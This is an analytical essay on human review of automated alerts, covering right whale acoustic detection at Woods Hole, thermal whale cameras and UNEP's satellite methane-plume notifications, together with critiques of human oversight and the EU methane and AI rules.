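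Researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts use buoys and underwater gliders to listen for these whales. An analyst reviews the software's detections before anyone asks ships to slow down. The researchers later recovered the recordings and used them to count the whales that the software and analyst had missed.

### From a call to a score

*Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales* (Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. Software on the buoy or glider traces each tone as a line showing how its pitch changes over time, compares the line with a library of known calls and suggests a species. Every two hours, the instrument sends these lines ashore by satellite. To save money on transmission and analysts' time, the researchers capped the data at 8 kilobytes an hour. The buoy sent only 20% of the lines from its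 first year.

The analyst sees the lines for each 15-minute period on one web page but cannot hear the sound. Following a written protocol, the analyst marks each of four whale species as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected". "Detected" requires convincing evidence, while "possibly detected" requires only some evidence. The *Guide to Monitoring Real-time Marine Mammal Detections using Autonomous Platforms* (2016) was an earlier attempt to make different analysts' decisions more consistent.

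Right whales make an "upcall", which rises from about 100 to 300 hertz. Humpbacks sometimes sing a very similar note, so the analyst also looks at the sounds around each call. A rising note that fits the rhythm of a humpback song probably belongs to the song. One that is off the rhythm, or much louder or quieter than the notes around it, could be from a right whale.

Analysts' public notes show how the protocol limits their discretion. An analyst saw two good upcalls in one February period but marked the period "possibly" because the protocol required it (WHOI, 2025). According to a March log (WHOI, 2025), a reviewer later withdrew two humpback scores because the calls were probably from right whales. In January 2026, an analyst dismissed one of the software's right whale classifications as mostly an artefact (WHOI).

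During the buoy study, the analyst reviewed the data once a day, usually between 7 and 10 am. A whale that called just after the review could go unreported for about a day, a delay that would be far too long for wildfire smoke alerts. Reviewing the data from each buoy or glider took the analyst 30 to 45 minutes a day, so ten would be roughly a full-time job.

### Comparing the scores with the sound

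The buoy floated off Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, and its microphone sat on the sea floor. It saved half an hour of sound every hour. After recovering it, the researchers reviewed 4,606 of the 15-minute periods from March to August 2015, both by ear and on spectrograms (charts of pitch over time). They treated this second review as the truth and compared the analyst's original scores with it.

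In *Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence* (2020), Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues repeated the test with a glider that surveyed waters off Cape Cod in 2015 and 2016. They compared 5,421 periods, and the results for right whales were similar.

| Test | Unit | Correctly detected | Missed | False alarms | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 15-minute periods | 87 | 62 | 0 | 42% |
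| Buoy | Days | 19 | 7 | 0 | 27% |
| Glider | 15-minute periods | 36 | 32 | 0 | 47% |
| Glider | Days | 23 | 5 | 0 | 18% |

Whenever the analyst marked a right whale as detected, the recording contained one. The two tests together had only 42 days with right whale detections, so the long-run false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% of such days. But it could not be close to 90%, which is roughly the share of outlines that UNEP's methane analysts reject.

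An analyst is less likely to miss a whale over a whole day than in a single period, because a whale that calls again gives the analyst another chance. If the analyst has an independent 42% chance of missing the calls in each period, the chance of missing a whale that calls in two periods is 18%, and in three it is 7%. On all seven days when the buoy's analyst missed right whales, fewer than 10% of the periods contained their calls. *Long-term passive acoustic recordings track the changing distribution* reports a similar weakness. Researchers used the same software on archived sound, reviewed its detections by hand, and missed 31% of the days with right whales. They were more likely to miss days with few calls.

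One limitation is that the same analyst, Julianne Bonnell, scored both the live data and the recordings. The recordings contain much more information, but someone who mistakes a humpback for a right whale on screen might make the same mistake by ear. A second listener who had not seen the original scores would have made the test stronger.

The glider study compared analysts' scores on data from another glider. Two newly trained analysts agreed with Bonnell on more than 99% of periods for right whales, but Bonnell found no right whales in those data, so this is weak evidence that they would agree when right whales were present. Humpbacks were a better test because they were common. The analysts gave the same score in 83% to 89% of periods, and in 4% to 6% one marked "detected" and the other "not detected".

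### Why this tests the software and the analyst together

The recording includes calls that the software never traced, calls that were not sent because of the data cap, and calls that the analyst rejected, and all of them count as misses. By contrast, when NASA audited its methane catalogue, it could count only the missed plumes that new software found.

Baumgartner and colleagues also looked into why each call was missed. In the buoy test, 67% of the missed right whale periods had calls that came after the hourly data limit was reached. Faint calls and interfering noise were also common causes, and a period could have more than one cause. The analyst chose the wrong score in only about one case (1.5%). Better training would therefore have done little for recall. Sending more data might have helped a lot, but it would have meant higher satellite bills and longer reviews.

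Recordings can't capture whales that stay silent, so Baumgartner and colleagues also compared the analyst's scores with aerial surveys. Observers saw right whales within 40 kilometres of the buoy on 14 survey days, and the analyst had detected them in the preceding 48 hours on 13 of those days. Observers saw none on 22 days, and the analyst had detected them on only three of those. Silent whales do not seem to have been a big problem there, though 14 days is a small sample.

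Recording quality also matters, because analysts ashore cannot restore calls missing from the recording. Baumgartner, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Near real-time detection of low-frequency baleen whale calls*, tried the system on a vehicle that travels on the sea surface, where breaking waves are noisy. Over 37 days, the vehicle greatly underestimated right whales compared with a buoy whose performance was already well understood, and they judged it unsuitable for managing ships.

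### The price of avoiding false alarms

Under the protocol, analysts are to be cautious because a false alarm can be expensive. It may stop construction or a military exercise, slow ships, or make fishing crews move. Baumgartner and colleagues say the argument for protecting whales first and accepting more false alarms is equally compelling. They call the choice a policy decision, which analysts have to apply to every doubtful detection.

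The "possibly detected" scores show what a looser rule would do. The miss rates in the table above exclude periods with this score, but many of those periods did contain right whales. If a "possibly detected" score does not lead to a warning, those whales are missed too. The next table includes these periods and leaves out only those in which the recording itself was inconclusive.

| Test | Rule for reporting a whale | Share of real periods missed | Share of reports that are false |
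|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | "Detected" only | 59% | 0% |
| Buoy | "Detected" or "possibly" | 29% | 3% |
| Glider | "Detected" only | 60% | 0% |
| Glider | "Detected" or "possibly" | 36% | 31% |

For the buoy, the looser rule looks worthwhile, since it halves the misses and adds only five false reports to 151 correct ones. Under the same rule, nearly a third of the glider's reports would be false. Humpbacks called very often in the glider's waters, which may have made doubtful upcalls harder to interpret. An agency could reasonably set a different rule for each site, but it would first need recordings from each one.

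An earlier glider trial used the software without human review. In that trial, 4% of the software's right whale reports were false, and it missed 26% of the periods with right whales. With an analyst, false reports fell to zero but misses rose to 47%. For humpbacks, false reports fell from 23% to 0.2% and misses from 62% to 34%. The trials took place in different seasons and waters, so Baumgartner and colleagues treat the comparison cautiously. If the comparison holds, the analyst was clearly worth having for humpbacks, while for right whales the case depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

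### From a detection to a slow zone

In the United States, a confirmed right whale call can lead NOAA Fisheries to declare a Right Whale Slow Zone. Sightings of three or more whales can also trigger a zone. The agency asks vessels to avoid the area or travel at 10 knots or less for 15 days, and it notifies mariners by email, text, radio and an app. In 2022, it declared or extended 77 zones, 47 of them because of sound, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dynamic Management Areas (DMAs) and Right Whale Slow Zones Declared During 2022* (2023).

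On 2 November 2026, for example, a WHOI buoy detected right whales in Cape Cod Bay. NOAA set a slow zone until 17 November (*Right Whales Detected in Cape Cod Bay, NOAA Issues Voluntary Slow Zone* (2026)) and later extended it to 29 November (*Right Whale slow zone extended in Cape Cod Bay through November 29* (2026)). Several zones are often active at once. When NOAA announced two off Massachusetts in spring 2026, one prompted by a WHOI detection and the other by a sighting survey, five others were already active in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic (NOAA Fisheries' *Two New Right Whale Slow Zones* (2026)).

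A zone has to extend beyond the microphone's range. Right whale calls carry up to about 9 kilometres in shallow coastal water, but the buoy's detections best matched aerial sightings within 30 to 40 kilometres, because whales move from day to day. According to Oceana (2023), a conservation group, zones triggered by sightings extend 15 nautical miles (28 kilometres) around the whales, and those triggered by sound work in the same way.

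Caution is more reasonable than it looks from the miss rates alone, because the zones last so long. One wrong score for a 15-minute period could slow ships for 15 days, whereas a whale missed one day may call again the next. If the analyst had an independent 27% chance of missing whales each day, the chance of missing them three days in a row would be only 2%. In practice it will be higher, because a whale that calls rarely one day may well call rarely the next.

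Canada's restrictions are mandatory. After many right whales died in the Gulf of St. Lawrence in 2017, Canada introduced measures that depend on where whales are at the time, according to *Near real time marine mammal monitoring from gliders* (2020). That paper describes another glider system, tested in the Gulf in 2018, which sends context for the sounds ashore so that a person can validate the detections. The system's developers also checked its performance after recovering the glider.

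### Do ships slow down, and what does it cost them?

NOAA Fisheries uses ships' AIS broadcasts to check their speeds, and its *North Atlantic Right Whale Speed Zone Dashboard* (2026) shows high overall compliance with mandatory US speed limits. Those limits apply to most vessels of 65 feet or longer in set places and seasons. Compliance may not be as high in slow zones, which captains can legally ignore. The same AIS data could show how many ships slow down after a notification. That figure matters as much as the analyst's accuracy, because if only a third of ships slowed down, even perfect detection would leave most ships at full speed.

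Baumgartner and colleagues list the harms of a false alarm but don't estimate their size. As a rough illustration, a ship crossing a zone 30 nautical miles wide takes an hour and a half at 20 knots and three hours at 10. If ten such ships crossed each day and all slowed down, a false alarm would delay them by a total of 225 hours over 15 days. The real delay could be much lower, because some ships would go round, ignore the request or already be travelling slowly near a port. For a fishing crew, the main loss would be the catch missed by moving elsewhere, which depends on the season.

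So a false alarm does less harm in a voluntary zone than in a mandatory one, and the case for a looser rule is stronger in the United States than in Canada. Too many zones without whales could still lead captains to ignore requests to slow down. One compromise would be to respond to a "possibly detected" score by sending an aircraft to look for whales, and to ask ships to slow down only if its crew saw some or more calls were detected.

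Missed whales can be expensive for the recipient of the alerts too. The US Coast Guard has gunnery ranges near the Martha's Vineyard buoy and postponed training when the buoy's detections showed that right whales were nearby. A crew that met a whale during an exercise had to cancel and return to port, so advance warning saved time and money.

### Thermal cameras and the one-minute check

A slow zone covers a wide area for two weeks, while a thermal camera can warn a crew about one whale ahead of the ship. The WhaleSpotter system, developed from research at Woods Hole, detects whales by their breath, which is slightly warmer than the surrounding air and water. Software flags a possible whale and sends a short video ashore, where an expert can check it in about 30 seconds. The warning can reach the crew within a minute of detection, according to *How AI is Saving Whales*.

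MarineLink's *Viking Yachts Tests AI Whale Detection Technology Aboard 70 Convertible* (2026) reports the company's claim that the cameras can detect whales two to three nautical miles away, day or night. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers two nautical miles in six minutes, so a one-minute check leaves about five minutes to turn or slow down. A small yacht can easily do that, but a loaded container ship needs much more room. The check would also have to stay fast when several whales surfaced at once.

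Seven of the 16 grey whales seen in San Francisco Bay in 2026 had died by early June, several of them after ship strikes. A camera on Angel Island scans for grey whales, people confirm what the software flags, and the Coast Guard can then radio nearby vessels (NPR's *Whales are showing up in San Francisco Bay* (2026)). The Coast Guard previously relied on vessels reporting whales by day, so the camera helps most at night.

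WhaleSpotter's developers want captains to receive no false alerts, according to Nautilus' *Ping You've Got Whale*. They have a good reason, since a captain who keeps slowing down for waves or birds will soon ignore the alerts. But a reviewer who has 30 seconds and is told to let no false alerts through will probably reject some faint whales, as WHOI's protocol does. Automation bias could also lead the crew to assume the water is clear when the screen shows no alert.

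Independent results from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. *How AI is Saving Whales* reports 99% accuracy with human review, but if that means 99% of alerts are correct, it doesn't measure how many whales were missed. Detections rose from 51,258 in 2024 to 129,974 in 2025, according to PWSRCAC's *Presentation on Tanker Mounted Thermal Imaging Camera to Reduce Vessel Whale Strikes*, given to a citizens' council that oversees oil shipping in Alaska. More cameras would raise that count even if each one missed as many whales as before. A yacht's trip from New Jersey to Florida in 2026 produced no detections, but without a separate lookout, nobody can tell whether any whales were nearby.

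WhaleSpotter could adapt the Woods Hole test fairly easily. It could save all the thermal video from a few cameras, have people who have not seen the alerts search a random sample, and count the breaths that never led to a warning. Observers on shore in San Francisco Bay could count whales that the cameras did not record, at least in daylight.

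## Who answers for a wrong alert or one never sent

The buoy had saved the audio, so Woods Hole could count the whales its analyst missed. Most other monitoring organisations lack such a complete record, so they seldom have to explain an alert they never sent. They are more likely to have to explain a wrong alert, because its recipients may object.

When an agency says a person checks its alerts, it could be promising fewer errors, a named body that answers for the alert, a record that others can inspect, or a way to get a mistake corrected. An analyst's signature alone provides little of this.

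| What review may provide | What a signature supplies alone | What the institution must add |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Nothing, unless the analyst had the time and evidence to reject the detection | Time, images from other dates, current maps and tests of how often analysts are wrong |
| A body that answers for the alert | One person's name | Acceptance of responsibility, and the power to withdraw the alert |
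| A record | Who accepted the detection | The images, the reasons, any disagreement and the detections that analysts rejected |
| A route to correction | Nothing | A contact, a deadline, a fresh reviewer and a notice to everyone who received the alert |

An organisation can check plumes thoroughly yet give companies little way to dispute its findings, or do the reverse. UNEP's three analysts check plumes much more thoroughly than EPA did, but a company that disagrees with them appears to have little more than a feedback form. EPA checked plumes only lightly but let operators claim a "demonstrable error".

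### An invented false alert

Suppose a satellite passes over a gas field on 4 May, and a model outlines a bright streak beside a compressor station. Three analysts accept it as a leak of four tonnes an hour. Their agency notifies the government on 7 May, and an official forwards the notice to the operator the next day. The operator shuts the station for two days, loses $200,000 and finds no leak. In June, its engineers show that the streak is a strip of clay that looks the same in images from the two previous springs.

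The analysts could have opened those images, but the agency's checklist required this only for faint plumes, and this one looked strong. The wind happened to be blowing along the clay, and the second and third analysts could see that a colleague had already accepted the outline. Each of them had 150 other outlines to clear that day.

### Why require a check at all

Even this company should want analysts to keep checking alerts. Without them, UNEP would have sent about ten false alerts for every real one during its first eleven months with the spectrometer models.

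The agency can also check an alert more easily than the company can. It has the satellite image, the wind data and the archive, and can use them before anyone shuts a compressor. An inspector who arrives four days later can't see what the satellite recorded. It seems fair to ask the agency to examine its evidence before the company bears the cost of responding.

Review can also produce reasons that a company can dispute. An analyst might write that the wind blew from the station and that nothing else upwind could leak. The company can challenge either point, but a model's score of 0.8 contains no reasons to challenge.

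The case for analyst review gets stronger as alerts acquire legal force. Kazakhstan is drafting rules that would require operators to respond to events detected by satellite, using data from MARS and Carbon Mapper among others, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026). An operator there could then be legally required to respond to a false alert caused by a strip of clay that looks like methane in satellite data.

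### Green's objection: the check may only reassure

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms protect people. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The policies cover oversight when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial.

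According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, partly because they rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Green argues that the policies nevertheless make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms, since a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. This gives agencies and vendors a false sense of security and lets them blame junior staff for failures.

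The best reply is that an analyst can check a methane plume more directly than a judge can check a prediction that a defendant will commit a crime next year. The analyst can look up whether the same streak was there last spring, and often has evidence that the model never received. Review has also been measured in environmental monitoring, where Wisconsin's office staff raised precision from 12% to 52% and the Woods Hole analyst issued no false right whale alarms in either test.

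That reply works for false alarms but much less well for missed events, as NASA's audit showed.

The second step of Green's argument depends on the first. Green worries about arrangements like UNEP's low detection threshold, where a detector too inaccurate to use alone becomes acceptable because a person vouches for its results. The low threshold is a sensible way to find more leaks if the analysts catch the false alarms, but if they don't, UNEP will send false alerts that an analyst has approved. Until UNEP publishes how often its analysts overrule each other, outsiders largely have to trust that the review works.

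The clay strip can't settle the matter, because even good review lets some errors through. If three independent analysts each wrongly accept 5% of false outlines, all three will accept one in 8,000. UNEP's analysts rejected almost 29,000 outlines in those eleven months, so at that rate three or four false ones could have passed by chance.

If the agency then tells the company only that three analysts verified the plume, Green is right about that agency, because it is offering the number of signatures as a substitute for evidence. His objection is much weaker if the agency reopens the case and can cite a published test in which 2% of its notifications proved wrong.

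Green does not propose abolishing human checks. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. Written justification would suit methane monitoring well. Public approval is harder for a UN body that notifies dozens of governments, since no single public could approve it, and a long approval process would let leaks continue. A pilot with published error rates would be a reasonable compromise.

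### Elish's objection: the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone absorbs blame to protect the technology's reputation, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the definition reproduced by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. Such a zone can arise by accident or by design.

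An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives three examples of people who could be held responsible for a system over which they had limited control: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

The agency in the invented case could easily do the same by retraining the analyst who first accepted the clay strip and announcing that it had fixed the problem. But the next analyst would have the same checklist and the same 150 outlines, and would probably accept the next clay strip. The government official is even more exposed to blame because the company's complaint will reach that official first, even though guidance called for forwarding the alert within a day or two and the official had no practical way to reassess the image.

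But methane analysts have far more control than a safety driver with a second or two to brake. They can spend ten minutes on a doubtful plume, ask for another image or reject the detection, so it would be odd to treat every mistake as the system's. In the cases covered so far, the person who lost his job over alerts was the director of Brazil's INPE, and later evidence supported his institute's data. The head of an organisation can therefore be blamed, and for political reasons.

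The agency can test whether it is blaming the right person by putting the 4 May scene, unlabelled, into the normal queues of ten analysts who have not seen it. If eight accept the streak, the procedure is at fault, and disciplining one analyst would achieve nothing. If only one does, carelessness or poor training is a more plausible explanation. In this example most would probably accept it, because analysts following the checklist skip the images that would have exposed the mistake.

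The agency should then withdraw the notification, tell the government and the company, and change the checklist. It should also look for other alerts that analysts approved without opening earlier images. That search is possible only if the software logged which images the analysts opened.

None of this would repay the company's $200,000. MARS notifications are not binding, so UNEP could say that the company chose to shut the station. The UN is also generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. A company in this position would depend on UNEP's willingness to correct its own record, which makes a formal correction process more important.

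### Why nobody complains about a withheld alert

Suppose that on the same morning an analyst rejects a real leak of four tonnes an hour at another gas field, mistaking it for bare rock. The operator doesn't know about the leak, and would have little reason to demand a notification if it did. People who live nearby can't see the gas, and the government can't ask about a message it never received. The warming from the leak is spread across the world.

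This gives agencies a reason to be too cautious about sending alerts. Suppose 100 real leaks come up for review each month. Under a loose rule, the agency reports 90 of them and sends 10 false alerts. Under a strict rule, it reports 70 and sends one false alert. If half the recipients of false alerts complain, complaints fall from about five a month to one at most. The agency appears to have improved, although it now leaves 30 leaks unreported instead of 10.

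Even someone who learned that an alert had been withheld would have trouble knowing whom to ask, as UNEP's figures for its eleven months with the spectrometer models illustrate.

| What happened | Number | Who should answer for any real leak among them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts rejected the outline | 28,738 | The analysts and whoever wrote their instructions |
| The outline was still waiting for review | 112,778 | Managers who decide staffing and thresholds |
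| Analysts verified the plume, but UNEP sent no notification | 2,017 | Whoever decides which sectors and dates qualify |

Most of the outlines in the first two rows were presumably false. But if any in the second row were real leaks, nobody misjudged them, because nobody had made a decision about them. Hiring more analysts might help there, but better analysts would not.

### Making rejections visible

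An agency that logs every rejected detection can check a sample of them. Suppose it draws 600 of the 28,738 rejections at random, mixes them with accepted plumes and known look-alikes, and gives the whole set to analysts who have not seen the original decisions. Reviewing the 600 rejections would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

If six of the 600 turn out to be real, analysts wrongly rejected an estimated 290 plumes, though the true number is probably between 100 and 620. UNEP verified 2,851 plumes in the same period, so by that estimate analysts would have rejected about one in eleven of the real plumes they judged. Finding that out would be worth 100 hours of work. The sample would have the same weaknesses as NASA's audit, because it would rely on analysts' judgment and leave out leaks that nobody had marked.

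The log would also help with individual cases. When another satellite or an inspector confirms a leak, the agency could check whether it had rejected an earlier detection at the same place. If it had, someone would have to explain the rejection, which until then had affected only the climate.

Agencies should publish both the share of sent alerts that proved wrong and the share of rejections that a second review reversed. Publishing only the first would reward them for sending fewer alerts. The IEA's list of things to consider when designing a super-emitter program includes rules for accrediting satellite operators, deadlines, feedback from companies and confidentiality, but these mainly concern sent alerts rather than rejected ones.

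Companies might use a published error rate as an excuse to ignore alerts, but without a figure they can already assume the rate is high. A stronger objection to publishing is that a public list of rejected detections would link companies to leaks that probably never happened. An agency could avoid this by giving auditors the full log and publishing only totals.

UNEP has released more of this record than most organisations. UNEP IMEO's *MARS-S2L*, the public package for its Sentinel-2 and Landsat model, includes a dataset showing whether each image contains a plume and whether UNEP notified anyone about it. The dataset's description lists no field for who reviewed the image, whether they disagreed or why a verified plume led to no notification.

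Even so, an outside group could use it for a partial audit. It could run the model on test images that analysts had marked as empty and ask independent experts to examine a random sample of the ones the model flags. It would have to avoid the training images, because the model has already learned the analysts' answers for those.

### What EU methane law requires

The European Union's Methane Regulation, in force since August 2024, gives the European Commission two duties that resemble UNEP's work. Article 31 required a "rapid reaction mechanism" for super-emitting events by 5 February 2026 and a public global monitoring tool by 5 August 2026. The tool should show the location and size of large releases from energy sources inside and outside the EU.

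Under the mechanism, the Commission must promptly notify the country where it detects an event and, where feasible, the producer. It must ask what they are doing about the release and by when. It must also contact whoever is needed to obtain and verify information about the event.

Article 31 does not require an analyst to confirm a detection before a notification is sent. The verification it describes covers information received about the event, much of which presumably arrives afterward. The article sets no maximum error rate and no procedure for contesting an alert. A false event could cause lasting trouble because the Commission must also publish methane performance profiles of countries and producers, which analyse super-emitting events and how they were addressed.

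Producers face less pressure to respond than under the suspended US program. Article 31 refers to a request and sets no deadline for an answer. It is also not among the articles for which national authorities must have certain minimum powers, such as imposing fines. Countries must set penalties for breaches of the regulation in general, but most had not adopted theirs when the European Commission's *Questions and answers on a set of recommendations* came out in 2026.

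There appears to be no public confirmation that either the mechanism or the tool was running by December 2026. The European Commission planned to launch a related project, its methane transparency database, in September 2026, seven months after the legal deadline. The EU's Copernicus programme also has a public map of methane hotspots, but each pixel covers about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometres (Stan, 2026, *Google and NASA JPL release an AI model that maps methane plumes*). That is enough to identify a region but far too coarse to identify an operator.

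The Commission may meet both duties with existing international tools, and it helped set up the UNEP observatory that runs MARS. If it relies on MARS, UNEP's three analysts will have reviewed EU alerts, but if it builds its own system, the Commission will decide how much review alerts get.

In November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 341 to 224 to delay some of the regulation's requirements for fuel importers by two years. The Council still had to endorse the change, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). The reported changes concern importers' evidence and reporting, not the alert mechanism.

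### Does the AI Act require an analyst?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is similar to UNEP's rule for plumes.

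The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, but not environmental monitoring. Software that alerts governments to methane, forest clearing or whales will therefore usually fall outside Article 14, however serious the consequences of a false alert.

The list includes some related uses, such as AI for dispatching firefighters or deciding which emergencies they attend first, so it could cover a European wildfire system that ranks fires for dispatch. It is less clear whether it covers a system that only shows smoke to a dispatcher. The list also includes software that works as a safety component in a gas supply network, which could cover some leak detectors that network operators use themselves.

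The Act originally applied these duties to listed uses from August 2026, but the Council and Parliament have both backed postponing them to December 2027. Even where Article 14 applies, it only partly addresses Green's argument. It refers to automation bias and calls for competent overseers, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors those overseers catch.

### Models that anyone can run

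Rules for agencies do not control what other people publish. Anyone can install MARS-S2L and follow a tutorial that goes from a satellite image to an estimated leak rate. UNEP IMEO warns that the model produces false positives and says users must validate any detection before using it. The model's Creative Commons licence restricts commercial use but does not require validation.

If a campaign group ignored the warning, ran the model over new sites and posted the nearest company's name beside each detection, nearly seven of every eight accusations would be false, going by Allen and colleagues' test. No UN analyst would have signed any of them, but the companies might well blame UNEP's model.

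The model that Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory released in September 2026 found 23,000 more plumes than NASA's existing product, according to Stan. At the 26 minutes that NASA's analysts allow for a difficult plume, checking them all before publication would take almost 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A publisher that can't do this could still label detections as unreviewed, leave out company names until somebody has checked them, and provide an address for corrections.

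Public models also help expose withheld alerts. The Google and NASA model found plumes at 24 of the world's 25 highest-emitting landfills, compared with 17 for the earlier product. The EU's methane rules do not cover landfills. Sentinel-2 and Landsat images are free, so a resident, journalist or rival company can now run a detector over a site that an agency has never mentioned and ask why the agency sent no alert.
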